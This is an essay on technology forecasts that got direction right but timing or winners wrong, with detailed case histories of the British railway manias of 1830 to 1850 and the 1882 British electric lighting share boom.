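# Technology forecasts that were right about direction and wrong about timing and winners

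## Five parts of a technology forecast: direction, size, timing, use and winners

A technology forecast is a claim about what a new technology will do and, usually, when. Companies and investors commit large sums based on these forecasts. Many have correctly predicted that a technology would change the economy but still lost money, because the change came later or was smaller than they expected, or because someone else profited from it. This happened with railways, electric power, the internet and mobile phones.

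In 1993 the American telephone company AT&T ran television ads that asked viewers whether they had ever done some improbable thing, such as watching any film they liked whenever they liked, and then promised, "You will." Mitchell (2011), in *How Tom Selleck predicted the future of tech*, counted twelve predictions and judged that all of them had come true. An AT&T-sponsored article in Wired (2018) traces the predictions to research at the company's own Bell Labs. But the ads were wrong that AT&T would be the company to bring these things to the public. They also got details wrong, as KQED's *Virtual Worlds* points out, by showing people making video calls from a pay phone, buying concert tickets from a cash machine and sending a fax from the beach.

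It helps to split a forecast like this into five parts and mark each one separately.

| Part | What the forecaster has to get right | AT&T in 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Whether the technology spreads and matters at all | Right |
| Size | How much demand, cost or capacity there turns out to be by a given date | Gave no figure |
| Timing | When the technology reaches a stated level of capability, use or profit | Gave no date |
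| Use | What people mainly do with the technology once they have it | Mostly right, on the wrong devices |
| Winners | Which firms, designs or countries end up with most of the market or profit | Wrong |

The two empty marks make AT&T's forecast look better than it was. "You will" has no horizon (the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to), so it could not have been proved false in any year. Mitchell marked it eighteen years later, and someone marking it after five years would presumably have been much harsher.

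Timing and winners often go wrong together. In *Timing Technology*, the essayist Gwern found that a 1988 book about the MIT Media Lab had forecast networked, pocket-sized computing remarkably accurately, and was struck by how few of the people in it had grown rich from those forecasts. The founders of Pets.com, which sold pet food online in the late 1990s, were right about direction and use, but the company went through about $300 million and its shares fell to roughly nothing. Chewy, in much the same business, had a market value of about $30 billion in mid-2021.

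### Why size and timing are hard to tell apart

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through its possible users, often slow at first, then fast, then slow again. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay on why technology forecasts fail, describes the usual path as a logistic, or S-shaped, curve. The number of users at time t is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where r is the speed of growth, K is the eventual number of users (the size part of a forecast), and m is the date when half of those users have joined (the timing part).

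Well before the midpoint m, the curve is very nearly exponential, and K (the ceiling) and m affect it only through the combined number K·e^(−rm). A technology with a small market that will level off soon can therefore produce almost the same early sales figures as one with a huge market that will level off much later. A forecaster who has only those figures cannot tell which to expect, however good the data. The same miss can also be counted as an error of size or of timing, because a sales forecast that is far too high for 2000 may be about right for 2008.

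Some technologies spread slowly because they first need complementary investment, meaning the buildings, skills, equipment and reorganisation that a technology requires before it pays. Electric lighting went on sale before anyone had a working electricity meter, so its sellers did not know whether to charge by the lamp, by the watt or by subscription, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's *Bubbles and Crashes*. Railways needed horses to carry goods to the station, and the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, although both promoters and opponents of the railway had expected it to replace horses, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

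The need tends to be greatest for a general-purpose technology, one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Its effects depend on what thousands of separate firms do with it, which makes their direction fairly easy to predict and their timing very hard to predict.

### How an investor can be right and lose

Investors' returns are a separate matter, because they depend on the price paid as well as on the technology's success. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's figures, a share in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the leading American radio manufacturer, patent holder and broadcaster, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Someone who bought at the peak was right about radio and had picked its leading company, but was down 97% within three years. Even counting dividends,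 the stock did not regain its 1929 level until the 1960s, by which time RCA made most of its money from television.

Lateness does similar damage, and we can calculate how much. Investors compare money at different dates using a discount rate. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, explain that a firm's discount rate is the return a project has to beat before the firm will go ahead. At a rate r, a dollar that arrives in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. Ten per cent is a reasonable rate for shares. Morrow (2026), in *The last century was great for US stocks*, reports the finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder's finding that American common stocks returned an average of 10.1% a year from 1926 to 2025. Anyone who ties up money in a new technology gives up roughly that return.

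Suppose investors expect a company to pay out $259 in ten years. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth $100 today, so they pay $100. The technology succeeds on the scale they expected and the company they chose wins the market, but ten years late. A ten-year delay multiplies the value of the payment by 1/1.1^10, or 0.386, so the $100 investment was worth only about $39 when they made it. The investors were right about every part of the forecast except timing, and they lost 61% of the value they paid for.

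An investor who can wait twenty years still collects the $259, but earns 4.9% a year instead of 10%. That is disappointing but hardly ruinous, and most investors are in a worse position. Anyone who has to sell when news of the delay gets out realizes the loss. The company also has to find another ten years of funding, and if it can't, the $259 goes to whoever buys its assets or tries again later.

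The result is sensitive to both the length of the delay and the discount rate. A five-year delay at 10% leaves 62% of the value. Gormsen and Huber find that large firms set their discount rates about three percentage points above their cost of capital on average, and at 13% a ten-year delay leaves only 29%. At 10%, a delay of a little over seven years halves the value, which makes it as large an error as forecasting twice the true profit.

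Discount rates also change for reasons unrelated to any technology. *Mr. Buffett on the stock market* (Buffett and Loomis, 1999) reports that between the end of 1964 and the end of 1981, the output of the American economy rose by 370%, while the Dow Jones index of leading shares went from 874 to 875. The investor Warren Buffett attributed this mainly to a rise in interest rates on long-term government bonds from just over 4% to more than 15%. A shareholder who had forecast the growth correctly would have earned almost nothing beyond the dividends.

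### Manias and bubbles

The difference between a mania and a bubble matters for judging forecasts, though people use the words interchangeably. A mania is a period of intense investor excitement, with rising prices and large flows of money, whatever its outcome. A bubble is a rise in prices that later earnings do not justify. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) illustrates the difference with the British railway mania of the 1830s. Share prices soared in 1835 and 1836 and then collapsed, which is what most people mean by a bubble. But shareholders kept paying for construction for another half dozen years, and by the mid-1840s the finished lines were earning them more than they could get elsewhere. By the test of earnings, this mania was not a bubble. The larger railway mania of the later 1840s ended in heavy losses.

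Other scholars define a bubble differently. *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026) defines it as a large boom in prices followed by a crash that wipes out the gain. Anyone can apply that rule to a price index, but it ignores earnings, so it could class the 1830s railways as a bubble although their shareholders did well. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only when it coincides with an influx of novice investors and a persuasive story about the future. In February 2000 the stock market valued eToys, an online toy shop, at $7.7 billion. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million, about what Toys "R" Us took in a day. The company closed in March 2001. If somebody had good reason in 2000 to expect profits to match that valuation, Goldfarb and Kirsch would call the episode a reasonable bet that failed. The earnings test avoids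 having to decide what was reasonable, but it can't be applied until years afterwards.

### Finding out what people expected

Grading a past forecast requires knowing what most informed people of the time expected. Nobody wrote this consensus down in one place, so historians have to reconstruct it from several kinds of evidence, all skewed in some way.

Prospectuses are detailed and dated, but promoters wrote them to attract investors. Promoters of the 1830s railways promised dividends of 10% to 15%. By one modern estimate that Odlyzko cites, the industry's return on equity was 5.07% in 1844, a good year. The promises are an upper limit on what buyers believed, and many buyers surely expected less.

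Eminent commentators, who had nothing to sell, could be just as wrong in the other direction. The economist John Stuart Mill wrote in 1836 that it seemed absurd that two of the new railway lines, the Great Western and the London and Southampton, could both pay. Both were paying very well by the end of 1843. A historian who read only the economists would conclude that informed opinion was against railway shares, while investors were putting a sizeable part of the national income into them.

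Analysts' forecasts change quickly, so the consensus they appear to record depends on the month one picks. eWeek reported that the research firm GartnerGroup Dataquest predicted in October that chip revenue would grow 27.5% in 2001, but soon cut this to between 5% and 10%. Survey results also depend on who is asked. In a Paine Webber and Gallup survey from July 1999, which Buffett and Loomis quote, Americans who had invested for less than five years expected returns of 22.6% a year over the next decade, while those with more than twenty years' experience expected 12.9%.

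Share prices at least record what people did with their own money, but a price combines all five parts of the forecast, and the discount rate, in one number. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, a theoretical paper with tests on American railways and the internet, shows how prices can rise and then collapse even when investors behave rationally. While a new technology is small, investors can spread its risks across many holdings. As it takes over the economy they no longer can, so they demand a higher return and the price falls. The resulting "bubble" is obvious afterwards but could not have been predicted. Some technologies have almost no price record. Bell's telephone companies placed their early shares privately, and in one of them twelve people held 56% of the stock. Shares with a face value of $100 sold for $50 in mid-1879 and $600 some months later, after a legal settlement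 with Western Union, the main telegraph company. Goldfarb and Kirsch could not establish who was buying or why.

Capital committed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because "committed" can mean different things. By one contemporary count, the British companies founded in the speculative boom of the mid-1820s had a nominal capital of £370 million but ended up investing £18 million. Subscribers to the railways of the 1830s put down a small deposit and had to pay the rest in instalments when the company called for it. Spending peaked in 1838 and 1839, when many of the shares were worth less than their owners had already paid in. Much of the money that went into railways in 1839 therefore reflects what people had believed in 1836, when they signed.

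### The selection problem

Railways, electricity, the internet and mobile phones are common examples in discussions of technology forecasts because they succeeded. The consensus was right about direction in all four cases, but a forecast of success cannot be wrong about a technology chosen because it succeeded. These cases help show how often people foresaw the success of technologies that did succeed. An investor needs to know how often technologies succeed when people expect them to, which requires also counting the expected technologies that came to nothing. The histories of these four would read the same whether they were four successes out of five expected technologies or four out of forty.

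Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to studying the diet of racehorses by looking only at champions. Finding that champions ate a lot of oats proves little, because the horses that came last may have eaten just as many. They instead started from a list of 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, some with a speculative boom and some without, and then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. Evans argues similarly in *Not even wrong* that people's mistake in dismissing the Wright brothers' aeroplane as a toy is no evidence that the next invention they dismiss will succeed. The Bell Rocket Belt, which carried its wearer for 21 seconds, stayed a toy. Evans thinks an engineer could have told these two apart at the time, though few cases are as clear. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would have required nearly two tonnes of it on the wearer's back.

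Financial history has the reverse bias, because people remember the booms that crashed. Goetzmann and colleagues found 394 three-year periods since 1792 in which American share prices rose by at least half. Within five years, prices had risen by another half after 144 of them and had lost the whole gain after 50. Because the periods overlap heavily, they represent far fewer than 394 independent events, and the researchers warn against inferring precise odds from the rarer ones. *Bubble Investing*, a study of stock markets around the world since the start of the twentieth century, puts the chance that a market lost its gains after doubling at about 10%.

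The famous successes are still good evidence on the other four parts. They show how large a technology grew, how late it arrived, what people did with it and who made the money. But because these technologies all arrived, they can't show how often forecasts get direction right. Estimating that requires looking at technologies that disappointed and at lists of forecasts compiled before the outcomes were known.

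## British railways, 1830 to 1850

Shareholders did well out of the British railway mania of the 1830s and badly out of the larger one of the 1840s, although the technology and many of the engineers were the same. Railways kept spreading throughout, so the investors who lost money had still been right about the direction.

The first mania grew out of a single 30-mile line, the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and paid dividends of 9% to 10% a year from 1835 (Campbell 2012, *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*). Promoters extrapolated from it to trunk lines more than a hundred miles long, whose shareholders had to wait for their returns. By Odlyzko's figures, in January 1840 the stock market valued a large group of lines, excluding the three with the best routes, at £14.9 million, while shareholders had paid in £18.0 million. A Bristol and Exeter share on which the owner had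 paid £40 sold for £15.

Then the lines opened, traffic grew and interest rates fell. Someone who bought one £50 share in the London and South Western Railway and took up every later offer of new shares had paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843. Their holding was worth £172, and in the second half of 1844 it paid dividends at a rate of 9.7% a year on the money invested, when government bonds yielded about 3%. That return was better than most railways offered. Campbell puts the average dividend of the established railways at 4.4% of paid-up capital at the start of 1843, which was adequate and rising.

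The second mania started from that success. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, gives these figures for the United Kingdom:

| Year | Miles Parliament authorised | Miles open | Investment (£ million) | Revenue per open mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 2,044 | 4.8 | 2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | 2,148 | 5.0 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 2,441 | 13.1 | 2,499 |
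| 1846 | 4,538 | 3,036 | 30.0 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 3,945 | 43.9 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | 5,345 | 33.1 | 1,833 |

Britain spent £44 million on railways in 1847, about 7.3% of its output and more than twice its spending on the armed forces. By 1852 companies had built roughly half of the newly authorised mileage and had given up or postponed the rest. Parliament authorised 8 more miles in 1850.

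Share prices peaked two years before spending did. Campbell's index of established railways rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 on 8 August 1845, lost 18% that autumn, held steady through 1846 and then fell to 734 by the end of 1850. Dividends peaked later, at 7.3% in July 1847, and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. Over the eight years, these shares returned about 7% in total, including dividends, compared with 57% for the largest non-railway shares. The index covered the older companies, which had the better routes. The average dividend on all ordinary railway shares in 1850 was 1.83%, according to *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko, 2024).

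### What six lines promised in 1836 and earned in 1843

The historian M. C. Reed compared what the promoters of six railways projected in 1836 with what the companies achieved in 1843. The six accounted for about a sixth of all the capital in British railways at the time. Odlyzko adds up Reed's figures as follows, in thousands of pounds:

| | 1836 estimate | 1843 result | Result as % of estimate |
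|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | 5,687 | 11,597 | 204% |
| Revenue from passengers | 613 | 554 | 90% |
| Revenue from goods | 433 | 287 | 66% |
| All revenue | 1,046 | 841 | 80% |
| Running costs | 461 | 320 | 70% |
| Profit | 585 | 520 | 89% |
| Profit as % of cost | 10.3% | 4.5% | 44% |

Revenue fell a fifth short, but the lines were also cheaper to run than expected, so yearly profit came within 11% of what the promoters had promised. The rate of return, however, was less than half the promised rate. If the lines had earned the planned profit at their actual construction cost, the return would have been 585 / 11,597, or 5.0%. If they had earned their actual profit but kept to the engineers' estimates, it would have been 520 / 5,687, or 9.1%. The cost overrun alone accounts for more than five points of the 5.8-point shortfall, and the lower profit alone for only about one.

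The revenue shortfall was also largely a matter of timing. Revenue per mile across the industry rose 13.5% between 1843 and 1845, and growth at that rate would have brought the six lines to about 91% of their estimate. The worst performer, the Birmingham and Gloucester, took in only 60% of its estimated revenue in 1843 because the connecting line to Bristol had not opened. Once that line opened, traffic rose 67% in a year. Odlyzko concludes that by 1845 the revenue estimates of the 1830s were right to within 5% or 10%, which is better than planners of large transport projects usually manage today. However, six lines are a small sample, and individually they ranged from 60% to 106% of estimate, so this accuracy applies more to the total than to any one forecast.

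Investors knew about the overruns by the 1840s, but had some decent reasons to think they would not recur. Large contractors would now build a whole line at an agreed price. Locomotives could manage steeper gradients and sharper curves, so lines needed less digging. A few lines from the early 1840s had been cheap to build. Engineers now estimated about £20,000 a mile, but left out various expenses that insiders could foresee. The companies paid more than £30,000 a mile, about the same as in the 1830s, partly because they were all bidding for the same land, labour and iron at once.

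Nobody has compiled a table like Reed's for the 1840s, but Odlyzko gives the approximate size of each error. Promoters officially projected profits of about 7% of capital. Construction cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30% to 40% lower, and running the trains took half of the revenue instead of the planned 40%. Together, these errors reduce the 7% to between 2.3% and 2.7%.

Engineers' estimates had become a little more reliable since the 1830s, but demand forecasts had become much worse, because the good routes had been taken and the new lines ran where there was less traffic or where another railway already carried it. In the 1840s the cost overrun alone would have left a return of 4.7%, slightly better than Reed's six lines were earning in 1843. The errors in revenue and running costs alone would have cut it to about 3.8%. Campbell reports that a committee of inquiry into one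 company, the York and North Midland, found that the parts of its network authorised before the mania were yielding 7.0%, those authorised in 1845 were yielding 0.6%, and those authorised in 1846 less than 0.1%.

### Short trips, and then goods

Forecasters repeatedly misjudged how people would use the railways. Engineers had developed the steam railway to haul coal slowly over short distances, and the crowds of passengers on the Liverpool and Manchester Railway surprised most railway enthusiasts. Promoters of the trunk lines then assumed that most passengers would travel the whole line, but in 1846 the science writer Dionysius Lardner published statistics showing that the average journey was 15 miles.

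Overestimating how far passengers would travel did little harm to the lines of the 1830s, because there were so many more passengers than expected that revenue was about what was forecast. The mistake became expensive in the 1840s, when companies made investments that only paid if people travelled a long way. They promoted "direct" lines that took the shortest route between two cities and missed the towns in between. They also paid high prices for neighbouring railways to control through traffic, and built branches to feed the main line. A manager of the North British Railway wrote in 1855 that its branches had "sucked it financially dry."

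Goods traffic was disappointing on most of the early lines, as Reed's figures show, and managers and investors paid it little attention afterwards. But goods revenue rose from £2.2 million in 1845 to £7.7 million in 1852, when it overtook passenger revenue, at £7.3 million. Odlyzko thinks the companies could have made more money from goods if they had foreseen this growth.

He attributes part of the blindness to the belief, held by most people in the 1840s, that a big invention would produce one jump in economic activity and then no further growth. On that view, it made sense to build every promising line immediately, before somebody else took the route. Hardly anyone argued that traffic would keep growing, and that a line that would return 3% if built immediately could therefore return 5% if built a few years later.

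### How people came to believe that traffic had beaten all forecasts

By the mid-1840s almost everyone, including critics of the boom, agreed that railway traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations." This was false if traffic is measured by revenue. Odlyzko traces the belief to a rule of thumb.

Promoters hired traffic takers to estimate demand for a proposed line. They usually counted the stagecoach passengers already travelling the route and doubled the number. Lardner endorsed the doubling in a popular book on the steam engine in December 1835. He raised it to a threefold increase in the next edition, in June 1836, and two months later he told a scientific meeting in Bristol that railways quadrupled the number of passengers. Others at the meeting objected that he had too little data, but within a week the directors of the Hull and Selby Railway were quoting the fourfold figure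 to nervous shareholders. George Porter, who ran the government's statistical department, put the fourfold figure in a standard reference book in 1838 and kept it in the 1851 edition.

If traffic takers assumed that passengers would double and they in fact quadrupled, a new line would take in twice its estimated revenue only if the average journey was as long as assumed. Somebody who travelled a third of the way paid about a third of the fare, so passenger counts could suggest more revenue than a line earned. The Midland Railway carried 1.81 million passengers in 1845, against an estimate of 551,000 for the three lines that had merged to form it. "Traffic" could mean either passengers or money, and directors with shareholders to reassure talked about passengers. The Birmingham and Gloucester's directors announced that traffic on their first section had exceeded their most sanguine expectations,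 but the company earned only 60% of its estimated revenue in 1843.

Newspaper readers could easily have checked whether railway revenue was far above the estimates. They knew that construction costs had doubled, that promoters had promised returns of 10% to 15%, and that railway shares were paying about 5% on average. Half the promised return on twice the planned capital equals the planned profit, so revenue cannot have been far above the estimates. In 1845 *The Times* reported that a witness had given a parliamentary committee tables showing that the estimated and actual traffic of several lines were nearly the same, but nobody seems to have taken any notice.

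The belief that traffic takers always guessed low fed the boom by making the official projections look like minimum figures. An investor could see a projected 7% and expect 10%, the return people commonly talked about. The belief also made an enormous network seem reasonable. Informed opinion in 1846 held that railways would replace most of the country's 25,000 miles of turnpike (toll) roads, which implied at least 20,000 miles of line within a few years. Britain's railways reached about 20,000 miles only around 1914.

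The traffic takers' method gives a much lower revenue when applied to the whole country at once than their estimates for individual lines implied. Porter had estimated from licensing records that stagecoach passengers travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. Twice that distance, at the usual fare of two old pence a mile (240 pence to the pound), gives just under £6 million a year. Goods brought in £56 for every £100 from passengers in 1845, which adds about £3 million, for a total of about £9 million. The estimates for individual lines implied at least £24 million, probably because traffic takers had counted the same coach passengers for several railways. Investors who wanted 10% on all the capital that Parliament had authorised by late 1846 needed about £30 million.

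Actual revenue in 1851 was £14.4 million. Odlyzko acknowledges this problem with his calculation, which was more than a third too low because it left out economic growth. An investor who had made the same calculation in 1846 would have badly underestimated railway revenue, but would have been right not to buy the shares.

### Who gave warning

Many people warned against the railway mania, but most worried about whether the country could afford to build the lines, rather than whether the lines would make money. *The Times* began a campaign against the mania on 1 July 1845 by asking where all the money would come from. James Wilson, the founder of *The Economist*, estimated that the country had about £60 million a year to invest in everything, and argued that building railways at the proposed rate would cause inflation and high interest rates. Both papers expected the finished lines to be profitable.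 The critics generally thought that the country could afford to spend £20 million or perhaps £30 million a year on railways. Shareholders were ruined even though spending from 1846 to 1849 averaged £33 million a year, not much above that range.

Warnings of this kind gave individual investors little reason to hold back, because a shortage of capital would affect the whole country, while they would keep the profits from a successful railway. The warnings may even have made things worse. In 1845, rumours spread that the government was about to stop registering new railway projects, which gave promoters a strong reason to hurry.

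James Morrison, a member of Parliament who had made one of the largest fortunes in the world as a merchant, worried that railways would make too much money and wanted Parliament to limit their profits to 6% or 7%. In an 1846 pamphlet he suggested that in 20 or 30 years the railways might have £560 million of capital earning 5%, or £28 million a year. Their capital reached £560 million in 1872 and their profits reached £28 million in 1875, so his forecast was unusually accurate in both size and timing. Yet Morrison does not seem to have noticed that investors were counting on profits of about that size by 1850 or 1851.

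Lardner came closest to identifying the problem. In the *Edinburgh Review* of October 1846 he put the cost of the new lines at £30,000 a mile, which was almost exactly right. Existing railways took in about £3,000 a mile a year and made a profit of about 5%. He calculated that for 9,000 miles of railway to do equally well, the public would have to spend £27 million a year and make 153 million journeys, compared with about 34 million journeys at the time. He then wrote that he had no space to pursue the subject.

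The passage was about 200 words long, on the twentieth page of a 25,000-word article, and Lardner never told investors they would lose money. Most reviewers wrote about other parts of the article. The article was anonymous, but several reviewers guessed who wrote it, and Lardner's reputation can't have helped. He had publicly doubted that steamships could cross the Atlantic shortly before one did, and in 1840 he had eloped with another man's wife. There was still time to act on his calculation, because companies spent more than £100 million on construction over the next three years.

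Investors had also learned to discount sceptics. The economist John Ramsay McCulloch wrote in 1846 that a large share of the new schemes would probably ruin their promoters. He was right, but he had been predicting poor returns for railway shareholders since 1832 and had been wrong about the lines of the 1830s.

### Whether investors could have known

Odlyzko calls the mania a collective hallucination. He argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough public information to know that the new lines could not pay on average, and that they ignored it for three more years.

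Campbell has a more charitable explanation, based on weekly share prices and dividends from 1843 to 1850. In a standard formula for valuing shares, the dividend yield is D/P = r − g, where D is the yearly dividend, P is the share price, r is the return investors require and g is the dividend growth rate they expect. A low yield therefore suggests that investors expect growth. Campbell used a logarithmic version of the formula to test whether that growth arrived. Railways with low yields raised their dividends faster than the others over the next two years. In the fourth and fifth years the relationship reversed, and the companies that investors had valued most highly did worse.

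He then compared railways with the 22 largest companies in other industries. Without allowing for growth, railway shares looked too expensive in 80 of the 417 weeks. When he allowed for dividend growth over the following two years, they did not look too expensive in any week, but when he allowed for six years of growth, they did in 41 weeks. Investors priced the shares as if they could see two years ahead and no further, which he calls myopic rationality.

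Campbell's evidence has limits. He uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected at the time. His main tests cover only established railways that were paying dividends, but much of the money went into new companies that had not yet paid any. He does find that the new companies' shares were cheaper relative to the capital invested, which suggests that investors were somewhat cautious. But a railway took several years to build, so buyers who could see only two years ahead could not judge what one was worth, however consistently they priced it against other shares.

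Campbell and Odlyzko agree that investors failed to foresee how the network's expansion would affect profits. They disagree about whether investors could have foreseen it, and the answer probably depends on the date. In the summer of 1845, dividends were rising and nobody knew how many lines Parliament would approve. Even Odlyzko considers the case against investors less conclusive for that year. By August 1846 the approved mileage was public knowledge, and Lardner published his calculation two months later. Campbell's argument that the expansion was hard to predict is difficult to accept from then on.

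Inexperience does not explain much of the Railway Mania. Campbell and Turner (2012), in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, studied the lists of subscribers to new railways that Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846. Clergymen and women, often portrayed as the mania's naive investors, supplied 1.2% of the capital, and the working classes about 0.1%. Merchants supplied 30.7%, and gentlemen, officers and the nobility another 34.3%. About a quarter of all members of Parliament invested. Railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors, which is evidence against the idea that they used the boom to exploit outsiders.

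The lists probably make investors look somewhat more experienced than they were. The 1846 list leaves out anyone who subscribed less than £2,000, which was ten years' income for a family like the Brontës. Subscribers could also sell their shares, so the lists don't show who held them in 1849. Still, the people who launched these companies were mostly businessmen, and they misjudged the total demand for railways despite their knowledge of trade.

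Many people at the time blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who controlled several large companies. In 1849 investigators found that he had manipulated their accounts, which had made dividends look healthier than they were. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in one of these companies, the York and North Midland. Her shares had cost £50 when issued, rose to £120 and were down to £20 by the end of 1849. But the scandal broke almost four years after share prices had peaked, and Campbell notes that inquiries into companies outside Hudson's control found little serious wrongdoing. Honest accounts would have exposed the problem sooner, but the new lines would still have had too few passengers.

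### Mergers, and a third mania

Most of the early companies disappeared through mergers. The *Railway Times* listed 64 railways at the start of 1843, and by the end of 1850 those companies and their successors numbered 25. The London and Birmingham became part of the new London and North Western in 1846, and the Midland was also formed by a merger. Investors who picked a survivor could still lose money. Charles Darwin held shares in the London and North Western, one of the strongest companies, and at the end of 1849 the shares were about 55% below their peak.

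The investors who did well mostly were owed fixed payments or had sold their shares. Big companies had bought or leased smaller ones on terms that assumed high profits, so the smaller companies' shareholders were paid whether or not those profits materialized. Lenders also did well, as did holders of preference shares, which paid a set dividend before ordinary shareholders received whatever was left. Railway bonds and preference shares paid an average of 5% in 1850.

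British investors drew two sensible lessons from this, but they lost money again in the 1860s. They had learned that traffic grows year after year, and prospectuses now routinely assumed that it would. They had also learned to buy bonds and preference shares, which had almost never defaulted, instead of ordinary railway shares. Odlyzko describes how contractors, lawyers and financiers exploited this preference by finding ways round Parliament's limits on borrowing. Ordinary shares fell from 62% of railway capital in 1850 to 40% in 1875, so they could absorb less of a loss before it reached holders of the supposedly safe securities. Buyers did not realise how much riskier those securities had become.

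The London finance house Overend, Gurney collapsed in May 1866 and set off a panic. Railway shares crashed again in early 1867, when investors discovered that many of the major railways were in poor condition too. The network grew from 10,000 miles in 1860 to about 15,000 by 1870. That increase of about 5,000 miles was roughly half of all the mileage Britain added between 1860 and the First World War.

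## Electric light and power, 1880 to 1930

In the spring of 1882, British investors eagerly put money into electric lighting. They were right that electricity would replace gas for lighting, and the boldest were right that it would also replace steam, but most investors lost money within two or three years. Even in the United States, which electrified faster than Britain, electricity did not drive half of factory machinery until about 1919 or light half of homes until the 1920s.

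### What people expected

The New Zealand Herald's *Electric Lighting*, a dispatch from London published in July 1882, reported that investors there were rushing into any electrical scheme and applying for about three times as many shares as the new companies had to sell. The correspondent considered the success of electric light and power "absolutely demonstrated" in both cost and efficiency, and passed on a prediction that gas would be used only for boiling kettles and cooking chops. The correspondent worried about conflicting patents and newer inventions. Investors knew about both risks, but thought that a company with the rights to a whole district would be hard to dislodge.

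Gas companies eventually turned to cooking and heating, but this took much longer than electrical enthusiasts expected. *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) reports that the number of gas customers in Britain tripled between 1890 and 1914, partly because of an improved gas lamp and coin-operated meters.

In 1882, *The Economist* agreed with the consensus about the direction of electric light but disagreed about winners and returns, and it was right about all three. *Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2011) quotes its article of 20 May, which was willing to assume that electric light had a vast future but saw no reason why the pioneer companies should prosper. The article expected competition between rival systems to keep the companies' shareholders from getting rich, though the people selling them the patents might. It pointed out that railway shares had never regained their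 prices of the 1840s, however well the railways had done since, and it quoted nine prospectuses that contradicted one another about whose system was best. A note in the paper's published version (2020) records that in December *The Economist* still expected electricity to pay off eventually, but not for the people who had bought shares in 1882.

Engineers in the 1890s had little doubt that factories would use electric motors, but many saw the motor mainly as a cheaper or more convenient substitute for the steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983) traces their views through the technical press. In 1891 Louis Bell told the Franklin Institute that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for businesses that needed little power. For large plants, he thought its value lay in bringing cheap power from a distance. A few engineers wanted a motor on every tool, which an 1895 paper called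 "the extreme view". By 1904 most observers expected nearly all large tools to have their own motors, and the engineer G. S. Dunn was "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon follow. Giving each machine its own motor became the usual method only in the 1920s.

### The Brush boom

Companies were selling two kinds of electric lamp in 1882. An arc lamp passes current between two carbon rods and gives a harsh, noisy light, which suited streets, railway stations and foundries. An incandescent lamp heats a thin filament in a glass bulb and can light a room, so its potential market was much larger. The American inventor Charles Brush had a well-regarded arc system. A British company, Anglo-American Brush, bought the rights to it outside North America in 1880 and demonstrated it all over Britain. In 1882 it hurriedly bought the rights to St George Lane-Fox's incandescent lamp.

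Anglo-American Brush sold concessions, each giving another company the right to use its equipment in a particular region. Most of the buyers raised the money by selling shares. Kennedy and Delargy find that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash from the public in 1882, about half of it for Anglo-American Brush and its 16 concessionaires. Thomas Edison raised only about £370,000 before 1886. Anglo-American Brush's share price more than tripled between April and June. On 16 May, the £238,000 that shareholders had paid in had a market value of £1.72 million, which fell by £600,000 over the next three days.

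Many concessionaires had little money left after paying for their concessions. Metropolitan Brush, which had the rights for London, raised £297,000 and spent £235,000 of it on the concession, leaving £62,000 to buy equipment and run the business. Brush's generators powered too few lamps to produce cheap light, and the company had no generator for the Lane-Fox lamp until 1884. Lane-Fox had already sold the same rights to somebody else. Kennedy and Delargy think many investors, perhaps most, could not tell arc lighting from incandescent lighting, and assumed that a company with a good arc system could easily produce an incandescent one.

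In August 1882 the directors of Anglo-American Brush paid a special dividend of 100%. The year's dividends came to about £268,000, more than half of what the company had received from its concessionaires and about twice what Edison spent launching his first central power station in Manhattan. In December the directors demanded more money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The directors and their allies did not have to contribute, because they had issued themselves fully paid shares. By the end of the year ordinary investors' shares had lost 80% of their peak value.

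By the end of 1885 all but one of the Brush concessionaires had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders had recovered less than 10% of their cash. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that shareholders in all the companies that issued shares in 1882 had together got back 43.5% of their money by 1914, including the value of any shares they still held. More than three-quarters of the payments came from two companies, Anglo-American Brush and Swan United, which sold the incandescent lamp invented by the Englishman Joseph Swan. An investor who had put £100 into each of 38 companies would have got back £738 of the £3,800, or 19%, over 32 years. Only two of the 20 companies set up to supply electricity ever earned their shareholders a positive return, and neither had paid cash for patent rights.

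The Electric Lighting Act of August 1882 probably delayed some power stations, but share prices suggest that it did not cause the crash. The Act, which many historians have blamed for the industry's slow start, allowed a local authority to buy out a private supplier after 21 years for the value of its equipment, with no allowance for future profits. Brush shares were rising sharply in April, when the government published a first draft that allowed companies only seven years, and falling in August, when the more generous final version became law. Investors in 14 companies that local authorities did buy before 1914 earned an average of 12.8% a year, according to *Shorting the Future*. That average overstates the industry's returns because it leaves out companies that had already failed. In their 2025 paper, Kennedy and Delargy accept that the Act held back investment in supply companies, since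 a wave of new ones appeared in 1887, when investors expected Parliament to extend the 21 years to 42.

The electrical companies of 1882 spent 40% of their money on rights to technology, mostly technology that could not compete. They left little useful equipment behind, unlike the railway mania, which left Britain with railways. One concessionaire that had raised £49,000 received £345 for its generating station.

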